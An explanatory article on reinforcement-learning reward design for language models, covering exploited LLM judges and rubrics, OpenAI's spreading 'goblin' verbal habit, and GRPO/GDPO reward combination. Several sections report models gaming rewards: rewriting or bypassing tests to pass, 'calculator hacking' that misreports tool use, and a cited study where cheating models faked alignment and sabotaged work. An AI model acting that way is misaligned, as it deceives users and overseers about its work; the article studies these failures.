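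A language model could help to catch wrong programs that pass the tests. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge programs without running them. Given one correct and one wrong program from the small models, it ranked the correct one higher about 89% of the time, but only 62% of the time when it had written the programs itself (chance is 50%). A second large model did no better on those same programs, so the drop seems to come from errors that are harder to spot rather than from a judge's leniency toward its own work.

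### A judge that rewarded headers and bullet points

Developers also use language models as judges when an answer can take many forms. A judge may respond to how an answer looks, which introduces errors that a string check could not make. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a case that was discovered by accident.

Su compared four reward mixtures on each of four models, for a total of 16 training runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking several facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. After about 400 steps, the judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump.

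The model had not learned the facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% of all 150 contained the reference answer or its main words. About 40 of the 47 accepted responses (85%) lacked the reference answer. The post's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but its table shows it is a share of all responses. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy in this sample was so far below the 95% on the training curve.

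The responses had become longer and more structured, with bold text, bullet points and sections of invented background. On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. When the judge graded the same SimpleQA responses five times, it gave an average score of 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Its mistakes were therefore systematic, and the policy had learned to produce responses that triggered them.

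To test whether formatting caused the higher scores, Su had a language model add headers and bullets to existing responses without changing their answers. The judge's score for the untrained model rose from 5.3% to 17.3% when GPT-4o did the rewriting, and to 20.0% when a newer OpenAI model did. The trained model gained 10 points in one of these tests and lost between 1 and 5 in the other three, which suggests its style was already close to the style that the judge scored highly.

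The test has a weakness, because a model that rewrites a response may also correct it. The newer and presumably better-informed model produced the larger gains, as one would expect if the rewriting added some correct facts. Su doesn't report how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer, which would have settled the question. The gap between judged and actual accuracy does not depend on this test.

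Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt that asks only whether two answers mean the same thing. Many later runs followed, and the problem did not return. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the original judge had failed in only one of 16 runs. If the new judge failed equally often, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 46 runs.

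Gupta and Joshi's survey describes other policies that converged on formulaic openings, which a judge accepted in place of an answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the features that earn undeserved credit from judges.

### Rubrics: errors by the judge and gaps in the criteria

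For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, there may be no single reference answer. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise. A poor response can score well because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately.

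The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. To find the judges' errors, they had a panel of three leading models apply the same rubrics to the same responses. At regular checkpoints, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

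| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the new credit given by the weak judge was eventually undeserved. The starting values partly reflect the method, because a criterion also counts as new if a judge credits it by mistake at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The increase from those values is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

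The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it only implied what it had to state, or when it was on topic but missed the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

A more accurate judge cannot fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical policy's responses from before and after it trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

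In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that a response could meet by adding content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that penalized unwanted content. During training, the share of the first type that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second type fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims.

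Such a rubric could plausibly cause this, since a longer response has more chances to include a listed fact and loses few points for an error. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with a rebalanced rubric, so the link remains a correlation. HealthBench scores don't show whether the responses improved, because 76.1% of the benchmark's weight also rewards the presence of content. The study used one training run per setting, and its evidence of lower quality comes from language models, which may share some biases with the training judges.

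The stronger judge reduced the harm. In a comparison across all four runs, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. The strong judge's own errors may have caused some of the remaining harm, so these figures do not show how much the rubric alone caused.

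Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside panel. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should move closer as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Because the measure follows the panel's score on the rubric, it would not reveal an incomplete rubric.

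*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some of the rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring every response to a question using those that remain. This makes it harder for a policy to exploit individual criteria or rely on a fixed template, but it does not add a penalty for false claims if the original rubric has none.

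## How a rewarded habit spreads to other contexts

A rewarded habit spreads when it appears where training never rewarded it, such as in another subject, task or prompt. For example, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B also boxed its answers to school science questions, although no verifier had rewarded it for boxing those answers.

A habit can appear in a second context without having spread from the first. The model may learn it there directly, because a reward in that context also favours it. Or the habit may already be in the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. To show that a habit has spread, researchers need to know how common it was in the second context before and after training, and they need to compare the model with one trained without the reward.

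### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

OpenAI first investigated complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar in conversation. A safety researcher had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, and no test score had dropped. The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

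Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which added a system prompt (text the model receives before the conversation) with instructions to act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Per response, goblin mentions were about 78 times as common with the personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the personality, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

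### The loop through reused outputs

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns to produce the word even more readily.

The fourth step can spread the habit beyond the prompt that produced it. If developers save a Nerdy response without its system prompt, the model learns to imitate it as an ordinary response. The next round of reinforcement learning then starts from a model that uses the word more often, so the reward has more chances to reinforce the habit.

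OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, soon noticed the goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt telling the model never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted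 to remove the instruction.

### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI has good evidence that the reward favoured responses with creature words, because it compared responses to the same task, although the 76.2% figure doesn't show how large the advantage was. The words themselves may not have earned the higher scores. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. The model would learn the words in either case, because training reinforces the whole response. But the cause matters for the repair, since a general reward for playfulness could produce new tics after the goblins are gone. OpenAI could test this by replacing the creatures with plain wording and rescoring the responses.

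The concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses is weaker evidence about the effects of training, because the prompt already includes a request for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about different topics.

The best evidence of spread is the parallel rise with and without the prompt. Shared weights could explain it, since the same parameters produce the model's responses under every prompt. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and raising that score by $\delta$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^{\delta}$. For a rare word, the probability grows by almost the same factor:

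$$p_{\text{after}} \approx e^{\delta}\, p_{\text{before}}$$

If training raises the score for "goblin" equally under all prompts, mentions grow by the same proportion everywhere, and the ratio between prompts stays the same. For example, mentions might double from 4 to 8 per 1,000 responses with the personality and from 0.05 to 0.1 without it. In that case, the 78-fold difference must come mostly from something else, such as the prompt or an earlier stage of training.

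The model may still have learned the habit directly in responses without the Nerdy prompt. Other rewards applied to those responses, and some may also have favoured playful metaphors, as judges with style preferences can. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out from the others but gives no figures for them. A training run without the Nerdy reward would show whether mentions of goblins still became more common.

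The evidence for the loop through reused data is weaker. OpenAI found creature words in the SFT data but did not report what share of the examples contained them or how many of those examples came from Nerdy rollouts. OpenAI says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded tic. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the loop as the established cause, which goes beyond this evidence.

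Shared weights and reused data probably spread the habit at different times. If OpenAI measured the parallel rise within a single reinforcement learning run, reused outputs cannot explain it, because they enter training only at a later supervised fine-tuning stage. Reused outputs could still explain why the habit grew from one model to the next.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality. The habit therefore no longer needed the Nerdy prompt. The increase could have come from GPT-5.5's SFT data, which contained creature words, or from training with the Nerdy reward. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used that reward to train GPT-5.5, which it could have done even though the model never launched with the personality.

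OpenAI removed the reward and the creature words in the SFT data at the same time, so a later decline in the habit will not show which one mattered. To separate their effects, it would need four training runs, one for each combination of the two. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that cheat on coding tests, includes a control of this kind, training some models on problems with exploitable tests and others on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

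OpenAI's text also gives no absolute rates, so a 175% rise could be from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or per hundred.

### Goblins in a controlled experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately taught small models to mention goblins. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) under one system prompt, then tested it under that prompt and others. They did the same for short reasoning, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and cheating on coding tests. They trained 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours, 15 training prompts and two base models.

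For each model, they measured how narrowly the behaviour had stayed with its training prompt:

$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average } B(\text{other prompts})$$

Here $B$ is the rate of the behaviour. A large $\Delta$ means the behaviour stayed limited to its prompt. If the model learned the behaviour at all, a value near zero means it spread almost completely to other prompts.

The table shows the results when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

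| Model and behaviour | Training prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | 87.9% | 87.1% |

When the model learned to mention goblins under a prompt that asked for a playful mentor, much like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between prompts to how close each one is to the model's default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions. Before training, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default prompt. The more the two differed, the more the behaviour was later confined to the prompt it was learned under, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

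Researchers tested whether the default persona carries a rewarded habit to other prompts. When they trained Qwen to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt but penalized changes to its default behaviour, goblin mentions under the other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

Earlier training can make a habit spread further. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to mention goblins, first under the default prompt and then under a different one. The average gap fell from 63.5 points without the first stage to 4.8 with it. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins by default. In a cleaner test, where the first stage taught the model to mention goblins but the second taught sycophancy, the gap for sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

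In OpenAI's case, shared weights and reused data may therefore reinforce each other. Goblins in ordinary SFT examples would change the model's default behaviour, and whatever it then learned under the Nerdy prompt could spread more easily. The small models are only loosely comparable to OpenAI's, because they learned from examples that all contained goblins, while OpenAI's learned from a reward that favoured goblins. The gap $\Delta$ is also measured in percentage points, so a habit could grow by nearly the same proportion under every prompt, as OpenAI reports for its goblins, and still count as narrow.

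Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a rewarded habit spreads in reinforcement learning, without any reused outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader with a loophole. The model could supply its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. The training prompt always described the model as a programmer.

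Before training, the model never used the loophole. Afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of responses under the programmer prompt, 41.8% under the default prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating. A rewarded behaviour can therefore spread to other prompts through shared weights alone, at least when the task stays the same. The result also suggests that instructions such as the one in Codex can be unreliable.

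### How a few bad examples seeded a habit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a habit can spread through SFT data. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 6, 10, 83 and 96 to make 57. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate program checks the solution against the original puzzle, and this oracle reward shows exactly whether the model solved it.

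In one study, researchers collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini for supervised fine-tuning and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This common filtering method also keeps any responses that passed by cheating. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to.

The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning with the same exploitable test.

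| SFT before reinforcement learning | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Near zero |
| All 15,599 examples | 96.3% |
| The same examples without the cheats | Near zero |

All three runs had the loophole, but only the model that had seen examples of cheating learned to exploit it. After SFT alone, that model still cheated at a rate near zero, so a test at that point could easily have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning then made cheating its usual behaviour.

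The form of the cheating also suggests that it came from the SFT data. This model almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any SFT, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also cheated without seeing examples, so they aren't always necessary. They aren't always enough either, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing them.

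Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in the SFT data while keeping the total at 2,000 examples. Three smaller models began to cheat later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. OpenAI does not report the share of contaminated examples in the goblin case.

The results so far show that reinforcement learning amplified a fault in the data. To test whether the habit spread, the researchers gave the models programming problems from two other collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, without training them on these problems. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the visible tests by copying their expected values or returning a fixed answer. GPT-5 nano classified the solutions, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators.

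On HumanEval, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit tests, because the models rewrote the test in the number puzzles but copied its expected values on HumanEval. This is plausible, but the new tasks were not very different, since the HumanEval prompt also supplied a solution file and a test file and told the model that only passing the test counted. The cheating rates are also shares of passing solutions, so they would rise if a model cheated no more often but solved fewer problems honestly. In runs with a penalty for cheating, the HumanEval rate fell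 from 38% to as low as 15%, which is better evidence that the training caused the cheating.

### From a verbal habit to deception

A goblin in a metaphor may annoy readers, but they can easily see it, and the rest of the answer can still be correct. Cheating, however, takes the place of solving the problem. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on the number puzzles, their reward rose but they solved fewer puzzles.

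Some habits also mislead the user about what the model has done. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's models used a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and its rate was 11.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. A simulation of GPT-5.4's deployment had predicted 1.7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it a form of reward hacking. Neither publication identifies the reward behind it, so the case shows a persistent deceptive habit but not how the models acquired it.

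Learning to cheat on tests may also lead to misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Khalifa and colleagues and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) both describe a November 2025 study by Anthropic, in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later pretended to share their developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. The survey also describes models that learned from examples of low-stakes cheating and then found new ways to cheat in new settings. Some of these models also misbehaved more broadly.

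One possible reason a rewarded habit spreads is that models represent cheating and dishonesty in related ways. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) tested this by steering, which here meant adding a direction associated with cheating on tests to the model's internal activity as it wrote. The model was given short stories in which a character had something to lose by answering a question honestly. Steering toward cheating made the model lie more often, and steering away from it made the model somewhat more honest. This suggests the two behaviours are linked inside the model, but it doesn't show that training on a flawed reward would have the same effect. A harmless verbal habit may have no such link to dishonesty.

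## Compound rewards: joint conditions and weighted sums

A developer who finds an unwanted habit can add a check that penalizes it, as Khalifa and colleagues did for cheating on their number puzzles. A compound reward combines two or more checks. Its effect depends on both what the checks test and how the developer combines them.

### Three ways to combine two checks

Let $r_a$ be the score for the main task and $r_b$ the score for a second property, such as a format. A joint condition gives a reward only if both checks pass:

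$$R_{\text{joint}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_a = 1 \text{ and } r_b = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gate counts the second term only if the main score reaches a threshold $t$:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} r_a + w\,r_b & \text{if } r_a \ge t \\ r_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A weighted sum always counts both:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = r_a + w\,r_b$$

An accuracy check that reads only boxed answers is a joint condition, because the answer must be correct and in a box. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. Verma advises using correctness as a gate, so that the layout is rewarded only when the answer is right.

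The table uses the question "What is 17 × 6?" again, with one rollout for each combination of correctness and format. The correctness check now reads the answer wherever it appears. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and boxing the answer earns 0.5, except under the joint condition. GRPO's advantages are in brackets.

| Response | Joint condition | Gate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 (+1.73) | 1.5 (+1.35) | 1.5 (+1.34) |
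| Correct, unboxed | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.45) |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.96) | 0.5 (−0.45) |
| Wrong, unboxed | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−1.34) |

The joint condition, like the earlier box-only check, pushes the policy equally toward boxes and correct answers. The weighted sum pushes twice as strongly toward correct answers as toward boxes, which matches the weights. Under the gate, the ratio is five to one, because a box earns nothing on a wrong answer.

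### When the weight cancels

As the earlier example of five wrong rollouts showed, a small format weight makes no difference when no answer in the group is correct. Suppose that all four answers are wrong and two of them are boxed. Under the weighted sum, the boxed responses earn $w$ and the others earn 0. The mean is $w/2$ and the standard deviation is also $w/2$, so a boxed response has an advantage of

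$$\frac{w - w/2}{w/2} = +1$$

and an unboxed one has −1, whatever the weight. The same thing happens in any group where only one term varies. If all four answers are correct, the format term again has its full effect, but there it only favours boxed correct answers over unboxed ones.

Groups in which every answer is wrong are common on hard questions. A model that solves a question 10% of the time gives no correct answer in 66% of groups of four answers and in 19% of groups of sixteen.

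The joint condition and the gate give every response in an all-wrong group a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from that group. This keeps the policy from learning to box wrong answers, but it also means that training can't start if success is too rare. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an example of this problem with an all-or-nothing reward for models that solve puzzles by generating video. Over 1,000 training steps, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a harder puzzle. Partial credit for intermediate properties of a solution lets the model learn before it can solve the whole puzzle.

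Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would preserve the format reward's weight. The advantages in the all-wrong group would then be $+w/2$ and $-w/2$, so a small format reward would have a small effect. But dropping the division creates a different problem when the reward terms have very different ranges.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed another solution. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes a separate advantage for each reward before adding them up. For reward $k$ and rollout $i$,

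$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group. The method then subtracts the mean of $A_i$ over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation. This last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

The weights now multiply advantages instead of raw rewards, so dividing by the group's standard deviation no longer removes them. The next table compares the two methods on a batch containing the mixed group from the first table and the all-wrong group, with a format weight of 0.5.

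| Group and response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: correct, boxed | +1.34 | +1.73 |
| Mixed: correct, unboxed | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| Mixed: wrong, boxed | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| Mixed: wrong, unboxed | −1.34 | −1.73 |
| All wrong: boxed | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| All wrong: unboxed | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Under GRPO, a boxed wrong answer in the all-wrong group gets three quarters of the advantage of a boxed correct answer in the mixed group, compared with one third under GDPO. The policy still learns format from the all-wrong group under GDPO, but the developer can now weaken this effect by lowering the format reward's weight.

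Liu and colleagues had a different motive. They noticed that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. With two rollouts and two checks, if one response passes neither check, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both, before the batch step. The paper also describes a group of three in which the rewards are 1, 1, 0 on one check and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. The paper wrongly states that GDPO would recover one, because the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when the weights are equal.

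Separate normalisation can also exaggerate a check that nearly every response passes. Suppose eight responses in a group of 16 are correct, and only one response, a correct one, lacks a box. With a format weight of 0.5, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +0.06 and each wrong answer −0.97. Under GDPO, before the batch step, the missing box lowers the response's advantage by 0.5 × 3.87, to −0.94, slightly below the wrong answers at −0.87. A correct answer can therefore rank last for failing the format check, even though the developer gave format half the weight of correctness.

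GDPO mostly did modestly better than GRPO in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools, such as a search function, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required layout. The table shows averages over five runs on a public test of tool use.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
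| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model of 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training, but the ranges of the rewards suggest a simpler explanation. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Without the division, differences in correctness can outweigh differences in format, and a group that differs only in format produces a small update. The division makes that update full-sized. So the same division that cancels a developer's weight may also be what lets GRPO learn a format whose reward is comparatively small.

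Other groups soon adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for search agents, weighting each normalised reward.

### Lower weights compared with a gate

Liu and colleagues also tested whether lowering the weight of a secondary reward protects the main task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family on mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and a secondary reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the secondary reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The model clearly exceeded it more often only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

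Cancelled weights could explain this for GRPO, but GDPO showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues argue that, in both methods, the model learns to meet the limit first, almost regardless of the weight, because the limit is much easier to meet than the mathematics is to get right.

They then replaced the sum with a gate, so a short response earned the second reward only if its answer was correct. The table shows results on AIME problems, with a weight of 1 throughout.

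| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the sum, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The gate recovered some or all of the loss, but more responses went over the limit. This is expected, because in groups where every response is wrong, the sum still rewards brevity while the gate gives no reward. On MATH, where the model was already right about 94% of the time, the gate did not improve accuracy with either method. Lowering the weight also had a more predictable effect with the gate, steadily raising the share of responses over the limit.

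Weights may still matter where the terms are closer in difficulty. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) added a penalty for incorrect code. Peak accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 43.1% with a penalty of 0.1, compared with 37.9% without one. Training was less stable with a penalty of 0.5, but that run started from a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's size.

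Gating the second term doesn't make it useful, either. *Thyme* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about images with the help of code, and counts its extra rewards only when the answer is correct. When one of these rewards was for code that ran successfully, the model wrote somewhat more code, but its performance did not improve. The model could still earn the bonus by giving a correct answer along with code that contributed nothing to it.

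### Rewards that exclude the word "python"

Compound rewards can also test an explanation. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with spurious rewards, its accuracy and its use of code rose together. If the switch to code caused the gains, discouraging code should remove them. The researchers therefore combined three of their original rewards with a no-Python condition:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{original}}(y) & \text{if } y \text{ does not contain ``python''} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

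This is a joint condition, so in the format version, for example, a response earned 1 only if it had a non-empty box and did not contain the string "python". The runs lasted about 60 steps, compared with 300 in the main experiments, but most of the original rewards had produced large gains within 50 steps.

Once Shao and colleagues added the condition, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the ground-truth reward still did. The incorrect-label reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as it had without the condition. On the harder AIME and AMC competition problems, it still helped, but by less. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed the same overall pattern.

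The no-Python condition had the opposite effect on OLMo2-7B-SFT. The format and incorrect-label rewards each lowered this model's accuracy when used alone, but with the condition added, Shao and colleagues report gains of 8.9 points for format and 5.5 for incorrect labels. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the condition than without it. Before training, both models were less accurate with code than without it.

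OLMo2-7B-SFT's gain is surprising because few of its responses could earn a reward at first. Only 2% of its MATH-500 responses lacked code. If training responses were similar and spread evenly over the questions, about 28% of groups of 16 would contain at least one response without code. When exactly one such response earns the reward, its advantage is +3.87. A joint condition can therefore make a rare behavior common quickly, as long as the behavior sometimes appears.

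In *Mirage or Method?*, rewarding correct answers on logic puzzles made Qwen2.5-7B use less code, while format and random rewards barely changed its code use. A correctness reward can thus steer a model away from poor code even if it doesn't check for code. A format reward gives no such signal, so the no-Python condition had to provide it.

Qwen2.5-1.5B gained about as much with the condition as without it. Shao and colleagues were unsure why it differed from the 7-billion-parameter version, but conjectured that the smaller model is better at reasoning in code. A simpler explanation is that the smaller model never wrote code before training. If it also wrote none during training, every response met the new condition, and the compound reward was identical to the original.

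### The missing control

Besides blocking a route to higher accuracy, the no-Python condition is itself a keyword reward that pushes Qwen2.5-Math-7B away from its better method. A reward for the word "python" has a Youden's index of +0.30 on the untrained model's responses, so a reward for its absence has an index of −0.30. The format result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that code caused the model's gains.

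Two explanations therefore predict the same lack of change in accuracy. The format reward may have raised accuracy only by encouraging code, and so had no effect once code stopped earning rewards. Or it may have helped in other ways, while discouraging code did about as much harm. For example, if the no-Python condition alone would lower accuracy by 10 points, a compound run with no change would mean that the format reward was still adding 10.

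Training with the no-Python condition alone would separate these possibilities. The first version of the paper does not report such a run in its main text or appendices, though it does report runs that reward only including "python" or only avoiding repetition. In their slides, Shao and colleagues describe the test as "X + No Python Rewards" and also do not list the condition by itself. The instructions for their public code list no such reward either, but they also leave out the compound rewards, so the omission is only weak evidence that the run was not done.

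The reported compound runs also don't include the random reward, which would have been a good substitute for the control. If a response with "python" always earns 0 and a coin toss decides whether any other response earns 1, the only consistent signal is the push away from code. Such a run would have tested the no-Python condition with noisier rewards and shown whether random rewards, which gave the most puzzling of the original gains, still produce gains when code earns nothing.

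### What the incorrect-label result implies

The incorrect-label run is separate evidence, because it pushed the model away from code in the same way and the model still improved. Shao and colleagues' earlier accounting of switches between code and ordinary language can be used to predict what should have happened. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in their results after 150 steps.

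| Original reward | Extra problems solved | After a switch to code | Result with no-Python condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 110 | 83 (75%) | No improvement |
| Incorrect label | 121 | 71 (59%) | Same MATH-500 gain |

If those shares measured how much each reward depended on code, the format reward should have lost about three quarters of its gain and the incorrect-label reward well over half. The format result roughly fits this, but the incorrect-label result does not. With incorrect labels, the model apparently found another way to improve, at least on MATH-500. The shares therefore describe how the model improved when code was available, but don't show how much it would have gained without code.

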